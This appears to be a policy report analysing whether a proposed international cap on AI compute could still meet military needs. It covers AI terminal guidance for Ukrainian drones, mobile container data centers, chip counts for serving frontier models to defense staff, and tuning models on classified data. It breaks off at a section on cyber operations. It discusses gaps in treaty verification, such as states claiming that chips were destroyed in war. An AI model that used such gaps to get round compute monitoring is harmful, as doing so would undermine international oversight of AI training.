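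The Ukrainian company The Fourth Law sells a small computer, the TFL-1, that takes over from a drone's pilot for the last 500 meters. The pilot selects the target, and the computer follows it with the camera even if the radio link fails. The company estimates that its first products add 10 to 20 percent to the cost of a drone, according to Ukrainska Pravda's *Ukrainian developer of AI systems for FPV drones attracts funding* (2025). RBC-Ukraine puts the price at $50 to $100 and reports that about 20 brigades were using the system.

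The benefit seems large. DroneXL's *Ukraine's AI Drone Revolution Hits Hardware Reality* (2025) reports preliminary data from one brigade in which the share of drones that hit their targets rose from 20 to 80 percent. CSIS found a similar improvement for drones with autonomous navigation, from around 10–20 percent to 70–80 percent. Conditions vary and manufacturers have an interest in good numbers, but a $70 part would be worth its price unless these figures are greatly exaggerated.

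These drones do not choose whom to attack. A programmer in Ukraine's National Guard told Euromaidan Press that existing systems have "task-level autonomy" for tasks such as tracking a target and steering the final approach (*Killer robots don't exist yet but Ukraine and Russia are getting closer*). The Institute for the Study of War explains in *The Battlefield AI Revolution Is Not Here Yet* that some of these tasks need little processing power or memory and no connection to a data center.

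In 2024, Ukraine's forces began buying 10,000 drones with AI, about 0.5 percent of the nearly 2 million drones the country built that year. An analyst interviewed by Breaking Defense (2025) estimated that the military's goal for 2025 was to have AI guidance in at least half of the drones it bought, or about a million.

Manufacturers rarely publish the size of their models, but the hardware limits how large they can be. A small version of YOLOv8, with about 3 million parameters, needs about 270 billion operations per second to examine 30 images a second. A cheap camera chip capable of a trillion simple operations per second could run it. An H100 can perform about 2,000 trillion, so a million drones with such chips would together have the peak arithmetic speed of only about 500 H100s. The drones would also be spread over a battlefield and connected by jammed radios, so an agreement on large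 training runs could safely ignore them.

Limited power also keeps large models off small drones. An H100 draws up to 700 watts. At that rate it would empty a 180-watt-hour drone battery in about 15 minutes, even if the propellers used no power, and the drone would also have to carry the cooling equipment. Larger aircraft, vehicles and ships can carry more, but their designers still have to divide the available power among engines, sensors, radios and computers.

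### Training a drone's vision model

An army can run its drones without a network, but it still has to train their models somewhere. Ukrainian developers train small models on small datasets and update them as the enemy changes its camouflage and decoys, according to CSIS. They often start with open-source models, which saves much of the training work. Ukraine's defense ministry can select useful recordings from its collection and let companies train models on them in a protected military environment.

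The small YOLOv8 model shows how little computing this takes. Training takes about three times as much computation per image as inference, or 27 billion FLOP. If a developer has 100,000 labeled images and shows each one to the model 300 times, the total is:

27 × 10^9 × 100,000 × 300 ≈ 8 × 10^17 FLOP

The MIRI draft's reporting threshold of 10^22 FLOP is about 12,000 times the computation used in this training run. The draft applies its thresholds to single runs, but even if it added runs together, a developer who repeated this one every day would take more than 30 years to reach the threshold.

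The next table compares this with two larger cases. The times are for 16 H100s, the largest cluster the draft would leave unmonitored, running at the slow speed assumed in all these examples.

| Model | Assumed training | FLOP | Compared with 10^22 FLOP | Time on 16 H100s |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small detector for a cheap drone | 100,000 images, 300 times each | 8 × 10^17 | 12,000 times lower | 8 minutes |
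| Largest YOLOv8 detector | 1 million images, 300 times each | 2.3 × 10^20 | 43 times lower | 40 hours |
| General vision model with 1 billion parameters | 10 billion image viewings, 256 pieces per image | 1.5 × 10^22 | 1.5 times higher | 16 weeks |

An imagery agency might want a general model like the one in the last row as a basis for many specialized ones. Under the draft, its developer would have to report the training run, although the run would be about 65 times below the threshold for a ban. Training would take two weeks on a single pod of 128 H100s, so the slow links between pods would not matter. A single H100 could train the small detector in a little over two hours.

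### Data centers in shipping containers

The market is growing for computers that move with troops, a middle option between those on drones and those in distant data centers. Anduril, an American weapons company, makes a container called Menace-I that holds a secure command post with its own computers, power and cooling. In June 2026 it introduced a version with computing racks from Amazon Web Services. Edwards (2026) reports in *Anduril Selected as AWS Preferred Edge Provider for Defense* that two people without special training can set it up in under 10 minutes, and that a truck, train, aircraft or helicopter can move it. This version comes with one or more racks and can process information up to some of the highest levels of secrecy.

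Speed of setup matters because ordinary temporary facilities for top-secret work take a day or more to prepare, according to Anduril's press release *Menace-I Brings Petabyte-Scale Processing to the Warfighter* (ASDNews, 2025). The company also argues that units at war cannot rely on satellite links to distant data centers. An Anduril executive told The Washington Times (2026) that Menace-I could replace data centers lost to Iranian missiles. According to DefenseScoop's *AWS, Anduril debut new tactical data center offering* (2026), he said customers in the Middle East were already deploying the container, and Anduril and AWS also expect to use the new version aboard ships and for analyzing flight data.

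Palantir and Armada offer a data center in a container with Nvidia's B300 chips, which are newer and faster than the H100. It runs open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, and an operator can disconnect it from all outside networks. *Palantir debuts 'war' data center in a container* (TechRadar, 2026) notes that there is no independent public evidence of how well it works in combat. The US Army is also buying TITAN, a mobile system that processes targeting intelligence, and expected eight over 18 months, according to *Army's TITAN platform moving into production phase with $192M delivery award* (Lawrence, 2026).

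A container can hold a surprisingly capable model. One server with eight B300s has about 2.3 terabytes of memory, enough for a trillion parameters even at two bytes each. A unit that loses its connection also loses fresh data, updates, and the option of sending hard questions to more chips elsewhere. Amazon's software can keep copies of images and other files on several containers, so they remain available when the network is poor.

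Fuel limits how many chips an army can take into the field. A server with eight B300s draws about 14 kilowatts, nearly all of which becomes heat, and cooling might bring the total to 20 kilowatts. A diesel generator that produces 3.5 kilowatt-hours per liter would burn about 140 liters a day to run one server, or 1,400 liters a day to run ten. An enemy can attack the trucks that deliver the fuel and can spot a hot container of servers with an infrared camera.

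The same server has more memory than the MIRI draft allows in an unmonitored cluster, so its owner would have to keep it in a declared data center. That is impossible for a container meant to move around a war zone. Yet the server poses little danger by itself. It computes about as fast as 20 H100s and would need more than a year and a half to reach the draft's upper threshold, even at the faster speed that Scher and colleagues assume.

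The pod proposal does not fit these containers well either. They are built to take in video and sensor data, which needs a fast incoming link. A camera that reported to inspectors by radio could reveal the container's position, and inspectors could hardly visit it during fighting. A government could also claim that the enemy had destroyed chips it had kept. A few missing servers would matter little, but 500 would equal 10,000 H100s, enough for a prohibited training run. An agreement could reasonably exempt a limited number of small mobile units and count them before and after deployment.

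### What secrecy hides

The public record probably overrepresents the harmless uses. Officials talk openly about chatbots for office workers, and companies advertise their containers, but neither has reason to describe the most sensitive programs. American civilian agencies must publish lists of their AI uses, but the Defense Department and the intelligence agencies are exempt. Congress also puts parts of its instructions and funding for defense and intelligence in classified annexes. Any exceptions to the pattern of inference and small training runs may well be in those annexes or in special access programs.

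A frontier-scale training run would still be hard to hide completely, since it needs thousands of advanced chips and many megawatts of power. Mazol's complaint about a lack of secure computing is some evidence that the Pentagon had no large cluster to spare in September 2026. But he was asking Congress for money at the time and was not speaking for the intelligence agencies.

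## Could capped chips run the most capable models for a whole defense establishment?

An agreement could permit inference but still make it impractical if the best models did not fit into a pod or if a defense ministry needed more chips than the agreement exempted. Published tests of large models give fairly good evidence on both points. The chip counts below are calculated from those tests unless another source is named.

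### Fitting a large model into a pod

Chips can run a model quickly only if its parameters are in their own fast memory. At one byte (8 bits) per parameter, a trillion parameters take up 1 TB. Sixteen H100s have 1.28 TB of memory, which leaves 280 GB for everything else, mainly the intermediate results stored for each token the model has read. That is not much when hundreds of people use the model at once. The *Kimi-K2 Deployment Guide*, for a trillion-parameter model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, also gives 16 chips as the smallest workable cluster, but for H200s or H20s, which have more memory than H100s.

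Commercial labs rarely publish the size of their models, so the best test case is an open-weight one. Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, released in October 2026, is a further-trained version of K3 with 2.8 trillion parameters. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* reports that it scored 65.7 percent on a test of coding agents, against 66.4 for Claude Opus 5.5 and 58.2 for GPT-6 Astra. It came first among open-weight models but 13th overall in a ranking based on more than 17,500 real work sessions, according to 问舟 (2026), *月之暗面 2.8 万亿参数 Kimi K3.1 Pro 开放权重，登顶 Agent Arena 开源模型榜*. It is therefore somewhat behind the best closed models, but close enough to show what running one of them might take.

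Moonshot stores most of K3's parameters in 4 bits each. Hyperstack, a cloud company, downloaded K3 and measured its files at 1.56 TB. The largest cluster that the MIRI draft leaves unmonitored may have only 1.28 TB of memory, whichever chips it uses. An agency restricted to such clusters could not run K3, the leading open-weight model, at its normal precision and speed.

A pod of 128 H100s could hold four copies of K3, since Hyperstack ran the model on 32 H100s with space for its full input of a million tokens. Newer chips have more memory, so fewer are needed. vLLM's *Kimi K3 Is Here* (2026), by the developers of a widely used program for running models, says that K3 "can barely fit" in one server with eight B300s and needs at least 16 of the slightly older B200s. If half of a pod's memory held parameters stored as compactly as K3's, 128 H100s could run a model with about 9 trillion parameters,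 and 128 B300s could run one with about 33 trillion.

Pod size matters more if negotiators want smaller pods, as they might under thresholds as low as the MIRI draft's. A pod of 32 H100s would hold K3 with little memory to spare. But according to Hyperstack, Moonshot recommends 64 or more chips because the model runs more efficiently when more of them share fast links.

Loading the model into the pod is a separate problem. Over a 1-megabit-per-second link, K3's files would take 144 days to arrive, and Moonshot released K3.1 Pro's parameters only 100 days after K3's. An agency would therefore depend on the occasional high-speed openings that Scher and Thiergart suggest.

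### What each limit costs the user

Limits on the links between pods mainly affect the largest models and the longest inputs, since everything needed for one request must fit in one pod. LMSYS's *Pushing the Limits of Serving DeepSeek‑V4‑Pro* (2026) gives an idea of the effect. LMSYS, which develops the open-source serving software SGLang, published tests of a Chinese open-weight model with 1.6 trillion parameters. One server with eight chips had enough memory for only a single request of a million tokens at a time. Splitting the model between two servers raised that to four, because each chip then held fewer parameters and had more memory left for the users' text.

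Agents, which are models that work through a task in many steps, usually reread what they have already read at each step. vLLM saves most of that work by storing the intermediate results. Under a pod limit, an agent would have to return to the pod that holds those results or reread everything.

Slow links inside the pod would do much more damage. *Joint Effects of GPU Server Topology, Parallelism, and Congestion Control* (2026) simulated K3 on 192 combinations of network layout, network settings and ways of dividing the model among chips. On average, communication took 89 percent of the time. The fastest combination finished in 0.23 seconds and the slowest in 3.55. These are simulations, and the average includes some poor combinations, but a treaty that slowed the internal links even moderately could waste most of a pod's computing capacity.

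A cap on memory bandwidth slows every answer. When many people use K3 at once, their requests together use nearly all of its parameters, so the chips have to read about 1.56 TB from memory to generate one more token for every user. Sixteen chips with 6,500 GB/s each, the current American limit for easier exports to China, could do this in 15 milliseconds, which would give each user at most 67 tokens per second. If negotiators cut the bandwidth to a tenth of that, each user would get fewer than seven tokens per second, about as fast as a person reads.

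Software can recover part of this loss. In *speculative decoding*, a small model guesses the next few tokens and the large model checks them all in one pass, so the large model reads its parameters less often. With this method, vLLM raised K3's speed for a single user from 118 to 370 tokens per second on 16 GB300s, a version of the B300 that Nvidia sells in racks of 72 linked chips.

Too little memory can limit a chip as much as slow memory. The H200 has the same arithmetic speed as the H100 but more and faster memory. SemiAnalysis' *Running DeepSeek R1 on H100* reports that each H100 handled 74 tokens per second with DeepSeek R1, an open-weight model from early 2025, when every user received 50 tokens per second. The companion page, *Running DeepSeek R1 on H200*, reports 982 tokens per second for each H200 in the same test. The H100 was probably so much slower because R1's 671 billion parameters,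 at one byte each, do not quite fit into the 640 GB of an eight-chip H100 server, so the operator has to spread them over at least two servers. When each user received tokens more slowly, the H200's lead shrank to about two to one.

### The H20, a chip with slow arithmetic

Chips with capped arithmetic speed have already been sold on a large scale. Nvidia designed the H20 for the Chinese market to comply with American export rules. According to Tang and Tran (2026), it was the upper limit of what Chinese firms could legally buy until the rules changed in January 2026. Their paper, *A Changing Export Control Landscape*, cites an estimate that the H20 is six times less powerful than the H200. The H20's memory is much less restricted. By LMSYS's comparison, a B300 has about 46 times the peak arithmetic speed of the larger-memory H20, with each chip measured in the number format it used, but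 only 1.67 times its memory bandwidth.

The H20 performed well for a single user. Eight of them generated up to 271 tokens per second with DeepSeek-V4-Pro, compared with 384 reported for the B300. Thirty-two H20s processed a million tokens of input in 44 seconds, although the chip's weak arithmetic should slow it most on long inputs. At that speed, an intelligence analyst who gave the model several thousand pages of intercepts would wait less than a minute for the answer to begin, and the same chips could process almost 2,000 such inputs a day.

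An arithmetic cap still slows a chip that serves many users. The chip fetches each parameter once and uses it for all of them, so its arithmetic speed matters even while the model is writing its output. Three tests with DeepSeek R1 show the difference. LMSYS's *Together with SGLang* (2025) covers the H20, LMSYS's *Deploying DeepSeek with PD Disaggregation and Large-Scale Expert Parallelism* (2025) covers the H100, and LMSYS's *SGLang and NVIDIA Accelerating SemiAnalysis InferenceMAX and GB200 Together* (2025) covers the GB200, which also comes in racks of 72.

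| Chip | Tokens read per second, per chip | Tokens written per second, per chip |
|---|---|---|
| H20 | 2,060 | 710 |
| H100 | 6,540 | 2,790 |
| GB200 | 26,000 | 13,000 |

The tests differed in input length and software, so the ratios are only approximate, but they suggest that a ministry would need three to four times as many H20s as H100s. A limit on arithmetic speed barely slows a single conversation but greatly reduces how many conversations a fleet of chips can handle at once.

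Better software narrows this gap too. In LMSYS's tests, successive software versions more than doubled each H20's output with DeepSeek-V4-Pro on short inputs, from 320 to 703 tokens per second. With inputs of a million tokens, the best result was only 177 tokens per second, so long documents still take much more chip time.

### How many chips half a million people would need

The Pentagon has about 500,000 people who use generative AI almost every day. Suppose each of them uses 100,000 tokens daily, counting both what the model reads and what it writes:

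500,000 × 100,000 ÷ 86,400 seconds ≈ 580,000 tokens per second

If 16 chips deliver 20,000 tokens per second, the department needs about 460 chips, or about 46,000 if agents use 100 times as many tokens. The 20,000 figure is an assumption, and the next table uses measured speeds instead. The speeds for the DeepSeek models are based on LMSYS's results and an assumed mix of 90 percent input tokens and 10 percent output tokens. The speeds for K3 come from SemiAnalysis' *Fastest GPU for Kimi K3*, a test with coding agents in which each user received 50 tokens per second.

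| Model and chip | Chips for 100,000 tokens per user per day | Chips for 10 million tokens per user per day |
|---|---|---|
| Assumed throughput | 460 | 46,000 |
| DeepSeek R1 on GB200 | 24 | 2,400 |
| DeepSeek R1 on H100 | 100 | 10,000 |
| DeepSeek R1 on H20 | 330 | 33,000 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro on H20 | 590 | 59,000 |
| Kimi K3 on GB300 | 72 | 7,200 |
| Kimi K3 on B200 | 150 | 15,000 |

A single rack of 72 GB300s could thus, on average, answer the everyday questions of half a million people with a model close to the frontier. A real fleet would have to be larger. If everyone worked the same eight hours, the department would need three times as many chips during the day, and it would also want spares and separate machines for each level of secrecy. The K3 speeds are also higher because agents reread the same text, which an office worker with a new document does not do. Still, even the slowest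 case in the table, tripled for office hours, would take fewer than 1,800 H20s, or 14 pods.

Fast chips cause trouble for the proposed link limit. At 18 bits for each uncompressed K3 token, a link of 1 megabit per second can deliver about 55,000 tokens per second to a pod, enough to keep about seven of 128 GB300s busy. Scher and Thiergart expect that compression could reduce text to less than one bit per token, which would make the link just about fast enough. This seems optimistic for new text, but agents would need less data sent over the link because much of what they read is already in the pod. Scher and Thiergart also suggest making the pods smaller when an operator wants higher throughput, but this conflicts with Moonshot's advice to use 64 chips or more. An agreement would probably have to raise the link limit as chips improve.

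### Why a larger fleet is a more capable one

Even a strict cap on the number of chips, then, would leave enough of them for office chatbots. The right-hand column of the table is more worrying for a defense ministry, because the newest models do better work when they use more tokens.

One reason is longer reasoning. A reasoning model writes out intermediate steps before it answers, which lets it try an approach, notice a mistake and start again. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3* says the model always does this and offers three levels of effort, with the highest as the default. Moonshot used the highest level for all the test scores it published. If a 500-token answer takes 50,000 tokens of reasoning, the model must generate about 100 times as many tokens as for the answer alone. At 50 tokens per second the user would wait 17 minutes, and at the 370 that vLLM reached, a little over two. A cap on memory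 bandwidth would therefore slow answers to hard questions the most, because they need the most reasoning.

A state can also let a model try many times. If one attempt to find a flaw in an enemy's software succeeds 10 percent of the time and the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of *k* attempts succeeds is 1 − 0.9^*k*, which reaches 90 percent at 22 attempts. In practice a model tends to repeat its mistakes, so the gain is smaller. The method also works only if someone can tell which attempt succeeded. A program can test whether a software flaw is real, but no quick test shows which of 22 assessments of an enemy's intentions is right, so extra chips would help cyber units more than political analysts.

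Teams of agents use even more. Kimi K2.6, an earlier and smaller Moonshot model, can divide a task among up to 300 agents that take up to 4,000 coordinated steps, according to Nvidia. If K3 ran such a team and each agent used 10 million tokens, the job would occupy four GB300s for a day. That is a small amount of hardware for one important task, but a lot if such jobs become routine. Harper reports that the Pentagon's staff had already created 100,000 agents on GenAI.mil by the spring of 2026. Most are probably simple, but if each used 10 million tokens a day, running them on K3 would take about 1,400 GB300s.

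The links between chips also affect how much electricity the agents would need. *First results from AA-AgentPerf* (2026), published in June by the testing company Artificial Analysis, gives benchmark results for how many coding agents a system can serve at once per megawatt. Racks of 72 GB300s could serve 91,507 agents per megawatt at 20 tokens per second each, roughly 20 times as many as H200s, according to the news site Forkast. At that rate, giving each of the 500,000 daily users an agent that ran constantly would take about 5.5 megawatts with the GB300 racks and about 110 with H200s. Newer chips account for part of the difference, but Nvidia also credits the fast links among all 72. A treaty that limited pods to 16 chips would give up some of this advantage, while a limit of 128 could keep it.

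Suppose an agreement exempted computing equal to 10,000 H100s, which is about 4,000 GB300s. Answering everyday questions would use less than 2 percent of that capacity on average. Agents that used 10 million tokens per person per day would need 7,200 GB300s, almost twice the allowance. The ministry could fit more work into the allowance by giving easier tasks to smaller models. Kimi K2.6 uses 32 billion active parameters per token and K3 uses 104 billion, so K2.6 needs less than a third of the arithmetic. But the ministry would still have to choose which staffs could run large teams of agents, and a rival with twice the allowance could run twice as many. Governments would therefore bargain hard over the size of the exempted fleet, which would also determine [how much they could train if the cap failed].

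## Could models be tuned on classified data with capped chips?

Capped chips could handle most of the tuning that armed forces and intelligence agencies have publicly asked for. By the usual estimate of training compute, a pod of 128 H100s could train a trillion-parameter model on a further 10 billion tokens of classified text in less than a day. The pod's memory and its slow external connection would limit tuning more than its arithmetic speed.

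### What public models have not read

Commercial labs train their models mostly on text they can find or buy. Little of it resembles an intelligence report, a radar log or a message in a military format. A general model can often work with such material, but it may misread an abbreviation or miss something a specialist would notice.

The US National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), which looks after the country's nuclear weapons, has been unusually open about tuning models on classified data. Siva Rajamanickam, who leads a tuning project at Sandia National Laboratories, says in Sandia Lab News' *Three national security laboratories, one AI model* that commercial models often do badly on questions about the agency's work because they have no access to its data. Si Hammond, who directs advanced computing in one of the agency's offices, expects the agency to need a lasting ability to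 train and retrain models on classified data.

Agencies may also want to change how a model behaves. *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No* (Biddle, 2026) reports that the Pentagon sought a version of OpenAI's technology with "minimal refusal rates". OpenAI says it rejected that clause and that the signed contract does not contain it.

### The Pentagon's plan

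In March 2026, MIT Technology Review reported that the Pentagon was planning to let commercial labs train military versions of their models on classified data. Until then, models on secret networks could read classified documents but not be trained on them, according to The Decoder's *Pentagon plans to let AI companies train models on classified data*. The training would use a copy of the lab's model in data centers accredited for secret work. The Pentagon would still own the data, and lab employees would see it only rarely and with a security clearance. Officials wanted to start with unclassified material, such as commercial satellite images, to see how well the models performed.

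A model tuned on classified data can repeat it to people who aren't cleared to see it. Aalok Mehta, who used to lead AI policy work at Google and OpenAI, raised this risk in comments summarized in Engadget's *Defense Department reportedly plans to train AI models on classified military data*. Instead of sharing one model, the department might need a separate version for each classification level, and perhaps for each restricted program. That would mean many small training runs rather than one large one.

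It is unclear whether the labs have started tuning models on classified data. The War Department's *Classified Networks AI Agreements*, a May 2026 announcement of deals with eight companies, concerns deploying AI on classified networks, not training it there. According to Breaking Defense (2026), Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, said some of the new suppliers offered open-source models, which he called a new effort for the department.

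Companies have been preparing the necessary software and buildings. In June, Palantir and Nvidia introduced a system that lets US agencies train Nvidia's open Nemotron models on their own data, on machines with no connection to unsecured networks, and keep the resulting parameters (Mitchell, 2026, *Palantir & NVIDIA launch air-gapped AI for agencies*). In July, the cloud company CoreWeave and the contractor Leidos announced that they would put CoreWeave's AI platform inside the sealed facilities where agencies analyze classified intelligence (Constantin, 2026, *CoreWeave & Leidos are building a classified AI cloud for US spies*).

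The Pentagon's 2025 contracts with four labs offer another hint. They were meant to allow "iterative refinement of frontier AI models" for intelligence analysis, cybersecurity and autonomous systems, according to The Intercept's *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* (2026). The labs could also receive the military's benchmark datasets, which would help them measure a model on military tasks without necessarily training it on secrets. The government blacked out the descriptions of work it added later, so that work could include classified training.

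By September the department was using military-tuned models on the unclassified GenAI.mil, according to Vincent (2026), in *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*. That same month, James Mazol complained that commercial data centers were off limits for classified training, which suggests that large-scale training on classified data had not begun, at least not in the programs he was free to discuss.

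### Israel, France and the American nuclear laboratories

In the most striking reported case, the Israeli military intelligence group Unit 8200 was training a language model on millions of intercepted Arabic conversations to build a chatbot that could answer questions about the people under surveillance. +972 Magazine's *Israel developing ChatGPT-like tool that weaponizes surveillance of Palestinians* described the project in March 2025, as part of a joint investigation with Local Call and the Guardian. The Jerusalem Post reported that the unit trained the model on spoken Palestinian and Lebanese dialects. Part of the story came from a public talk by a former military technologist who said he had overseen the project, according to the Guardian's article, reprinted in the Irish Examiner as *Israeli military creating ChatGPT-like tool using vast collection of Palestinian surveillance data*.

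The amount of text need not be large by a commercial lab's standards. As a hypothetical example, if the unit had 10 million conversations averaging 1,000 tokens each, the total would be 10 billion tokens.

France has paired a domestic lab with a classified supercomputer. In January 2026 its armed forces ministry signed a framework agreement with the French company Mistral AI, which said it would fine-tune models on defense data and run them on France's own infrastructure (The Star's *France's armed forces ministry awards Mistral AI framework agreement* (2026)). The ministry's supercomputer, Asgard, is meant both to train and to run models that cannot leave a secure site, according to Army Recognition's *U.S. faces competition in military AI race from French Asgard*. RSIS (2026), a school of international studies in Singapore, reports that Asgard has been operating since September 2025 and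 uses Nvidia chips. Before it opened, the head of the ministry's AI agency told the French Ministry of Defence that France had no comparably powerful machine that could handle classified information. If France joined an international agreement, it would have to decide whether to count Asgard as exempted defense compute, which would mean accepting a cap on a machine it built partly for training.

Only the American nuclear laboratories have published detailed numbers. Sandia, Los Alamos and Lawrence Livermore each have data that they cannot easily share, so each trains a copy of the same model on its own data, and they periodically average the parameters. They had a working prototype by December 2025, according to insideHPC's *3 National Security Labs, 1 Federated Learning AI Model* (2025). Carlson's *Federated LLM Training Across NNSA Labs* (2026) describes trials with public scientific papers,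 which let the researchers compare the shared model with one trained in the ordinary way. Training a 70-billion-parameter Llama model for two passes over 2 billion tokens took 38 hours on 64 AMD chips.

That run used about 1.7 × 10^21 FLOP by the usual rule, a sixth of the MIRI draft's reporting threshold. Sandia's initial set of its own data is much smaller, about 150 million tokens. At the same speed, the 64 chips could process it twice in less than three hours.

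### From searching files to retraining the model

The least compute-intensive way to give a model classified information is *retrieval*, which involves no training. Software searches the agency's files and gives the model the most relevant passages along with the user's question. Los Alamos has such a chatbot, Terrier, on its classified network. It searches more than 2 million documents, some from the 1940s (Bartman 2026, *Fetching for knowledge*).

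Retrieval also suits classified work because the software can check a user's clearance before opening a file. But Carlson points out that it is less useful when one laboratory is not allowed to show its files to another. A few retrieved passages are also unlikely to teach a model an unfamiliar dialect.

The next cheapest method is to train *low-rank adapters*. A model stores most of its parameters in large tables of numbers, called matrices. The developer leaves each matrix *W* unchanged and trains two thin matrices, *B* and *A*, whose product is added to it:

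W′ = W + BA

If *W* has 10,000 rows and 10,000 columns, it contains 100 million numbers. With a width of 16, *B* and *A* together contain 320,000, about 0.3 percent as many. Training just these numbers saves a lot of memory but only about a third of the arithmetic, because the computer still has to run every token forward and backward through the whole model.

In *full fine-tuning*, the developer adjusts every parameter, usually with examples of questions and good answers. *Continued pretraining* also adjusts every parameter, but the model learns by predicting the next token in raw documents, as it did in its original training. It can absorb more facts and vocabulary this way, but it needs much more text.

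Reinforcement learning usually takes the most computation per task, because the model has to write many attempts before the developer can adjust it. In the nuclear laboratories' project, a second language model judged the attempts. Carlson reports that reinforcement learning gave better results than the simpler methods but took much more computation. Separate pods could generate the attempts with little communication between them, so reinforcement learning is a weak point of the cap.

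### One trillion parameters on one pod

Suppose an agency wants to tune a model with a trillion parameters, 50 billion of them active for each token. It has a pod of 128 H100s that run at 40 percent of their peak speed of about 10^15 FLOP per second, so the pod achieves about 5.1 × 10^16. Ten billion tokens then take:

6 × 50 × 10^9 × 10 × 10^9 ÷ (5.1 × 10^16) ≈ 59,000 seconds, or about 16 hours

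The table gives similar calculations for the other methods. The reinforcement learning calculation assumes ten rounds. In each round, the model makes 64 attempts at each of 10,000 tasks and writes 20,000 tokens per attempt. The calculation also assumes the pod generates tokens as fast as the H100s in LMSYS's test with DeepSeek R1.

| Method | Amount of data | Time on the pod | Memory for the model and its training |
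|---|---|---|---|
| Retrieval | Any | No training | 2 TB |
| Adapters | 100 million tokens | 7 minutes | Slightly over 2 TB |
| Full fine-tuning | 1 billion tokens | 1.6 hours | 16 TB |
| Continued pretraining | 10 billion tokens | 16 hours | 16 TB |
| Continued pretraining | 1 trillion tokens | 68 days | 16 TB |
| Reinforcement learning | 128 billion tokens of attempts | 13 days | 16 TB, or slightly over 2 TB with adapters |

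The 40 percent figure may be too high for a government laboratory. In the NNSA tests, each H100 processed 391 tokens per second while training the 70-billion-parameter model, about 16 percent of its peak. At that rate, training on 10 billion tokens would take 40 hours, and training on a trillion would take 165 days.

Ten billion tokens is 20 million pages at 500 tokens a page. The Pentagon's entire backlog of 140 million pages would take the pod less than five days at the faster speed. Only an agency that collects communications in bulk is likely to have a trillion tokens of useful text.

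The trillion-token run would also break the MIRI draft's rules. It would use 3 × 10^23 FLOP, three times the draft's limit on further training of finished models, and the pod would pass that limit after about 23 days.

### Memory and the slow link

Memory limits full fine-tuning before time does. In the standard method, each parameter takes up 2 bytes, its gradient another 2, a more precise copy of the parameter 4, and two running averages used to update it 8 in total. At 16 bytes per parameter, the whole model needs 16 TB, but 128 H100s have only about 10 TB. Training an adapter with 3 billion parameters instead would need only 48 GB on top of the 2 TB for the unchanged model.

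The memory shortage would not reliably prevent full fine-tuning. A pod of 128 of the newer B300s has about 37 TB, which is more than enough. With H100s, an operator could keep part of the data in the servers' ordinary memory, which is often 2 TB per server, or 32 TB across the pod's 16 servers. Moving data back and forth would slow training somewhat. To prevent full fine-tuning by limiting memory, negotiators would have to limit ordinary memory as well.

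The link that Scher and Thiergart propose would limit tuning more often. At 4 bytes per token, 10 billion tokens are 40 GB, which would take 3.7 days to enter the pod at 1 megabit per second, several times longer than the training itself. A trillion tokens would take about a year. Compression would shorten these transfers, as would the faster incoming link that video already requires.

Getting a tuned model out of a pod is harder, because the cap has to restrict outgoing data. Sending 2 TB of changed parameters to another pod would take about 185 days, so a fully tuned model would in practice be stuck in the pod where it was trained. A 6 GB adapter would take about 13 hours. An agency that wanted to use its tuned model on many pods would therefore have good reason to choose adapters, unless the agreement allowed it to carry disks between pods.

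The same arithmetic applies to agencies that want to pool what their models have learned. The three nuclear laboratories averaged their parameters in eight rounds, which took 28 hours with an 8-billion-parameter model. Over 1-megabit links, eight rounds of sending and receiving the parameters would take about 24 days for that model and about eight years for one with a trillion parameters. Exchanging the 6 GB adapters instead would take nine days.

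### Is a tuned model better than a newer one?

How much tuning a military needs depends on whether a tuned model does better than the next general model, which the military could install without training anything. There is little public evidence on this, and the results most favorable to tuning come from a company that sells it.

Scale AI's *Scale and NVIDIA Make Open Models Mission-Ready* (December 2026) describes a small open model that the company fine-tuned for a Pentagon customer to write intelligence reports. Scale AI says the model outperforms systems built on frontier models at less than 1 percent of the cost and can run in the field without a connection. The company gives no scores and does not name the frontier models or say who judged the writing. The cost claim is easier to believe, because small models are much cheaper to run.

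Scale AI gives more detail about an unclassified project in which its researchers trained Nvidia's Nemotron 3.5 Lightning, a model with 30 billion parameters, to search the web and collect evidence from several sources. The tuned version scored 7 to 11 points higher than the original on each of four research benchmarks, without losing general knowledge. The researchers checked more than 54,000 runs for web pages that contained the benchmark answers, and the gains remained after they blocked those pages. This is decent evidence that tuning improves a small model at a particular job, but it does not show whether the tuned model would beat a newer or much larger one.

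Small models would also make an exemption less important for tuning. Full fine-tuning of a 30-billion-parameter model takes about 480 GB of memory, which fits in one server with eight H100s. Nemotron 3.5 Lightning has about 3 billion active parameters, so the same server could train it on 10 billion tokens in about 16 hours. Even the MIRI draft would leave a cluster of that size unmonitored.

Pentagon officials seem to care more about having the latest general models. Michael told reporters that the leader in AI changes every month or even every week, and that relying on one model had been a mistake because it might have fallen behind. Another official told Vincent that 20 minutes with Claude at home could replace four hours of work on government systems. The official said this was because the government systems lacked agents and a connection to email, neither of which requires training on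 classified data.

New releases also shorten the useful life of a tuned model. An agency that had spent 68 days tuning Kimi K3 would have had only about a month to use the result before K3.1 Pro appeared. It could keep its data, but it would have to train a new adapter or repeat the whole run for the new model. Tuning on 10 billion tokens would take less than a day each time.

Tuning is probably most valuable for subjects on which the next public model will be no better than the last, such as a dialect spoken mostly on the phone, sonar recordings or the results of old nuclear tests. For writing, planning and programming, an agency would often do better to install the newest model and connect it to its files. If so, most agencies would need many short training runs on modest amounts of data, which a pod with enough memory and a fast incoming link could do.

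## Which missions could require a state to train a frontier model itself?

A capped pod can tune an existing model on secret files, but it would need decades to train a new frontier model. The cap would therefore hurt a state most if some mission could not rely on a model trained by someone else. The most likely candidates are hacking, mass interception, codebreaking, weapons design and automated research. All of them can use a lot of computing, but much of it goes into running trained models or into scientific calculations that involve no AI.

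The table gives a judgment on each mission. The reasons follow below.

| Mission | Main need | Best argument for a state's own frontier training |
|---|---|---|
| Offensive cyber operations | A frontier model from any source, plus heavy reinforcement learning | An attacker gains little from a model that the defenders also have |
| Defensive cyber operations | A frontier model from any source | A company might withhold its best model |
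| Signals intelligence | Inference on a huge scale | An agency may hold more text than a commercial lab |
| Codebreaking | Ordinary computation, and a frontier model to find new attacks | Companies stop their models from helping |
| Weapons design and simulation | Scientific computing | Secret physics data |
| Automated military research | A frontier model and a lot of inference | A better model speeds up every project at once |

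### Cyber operations

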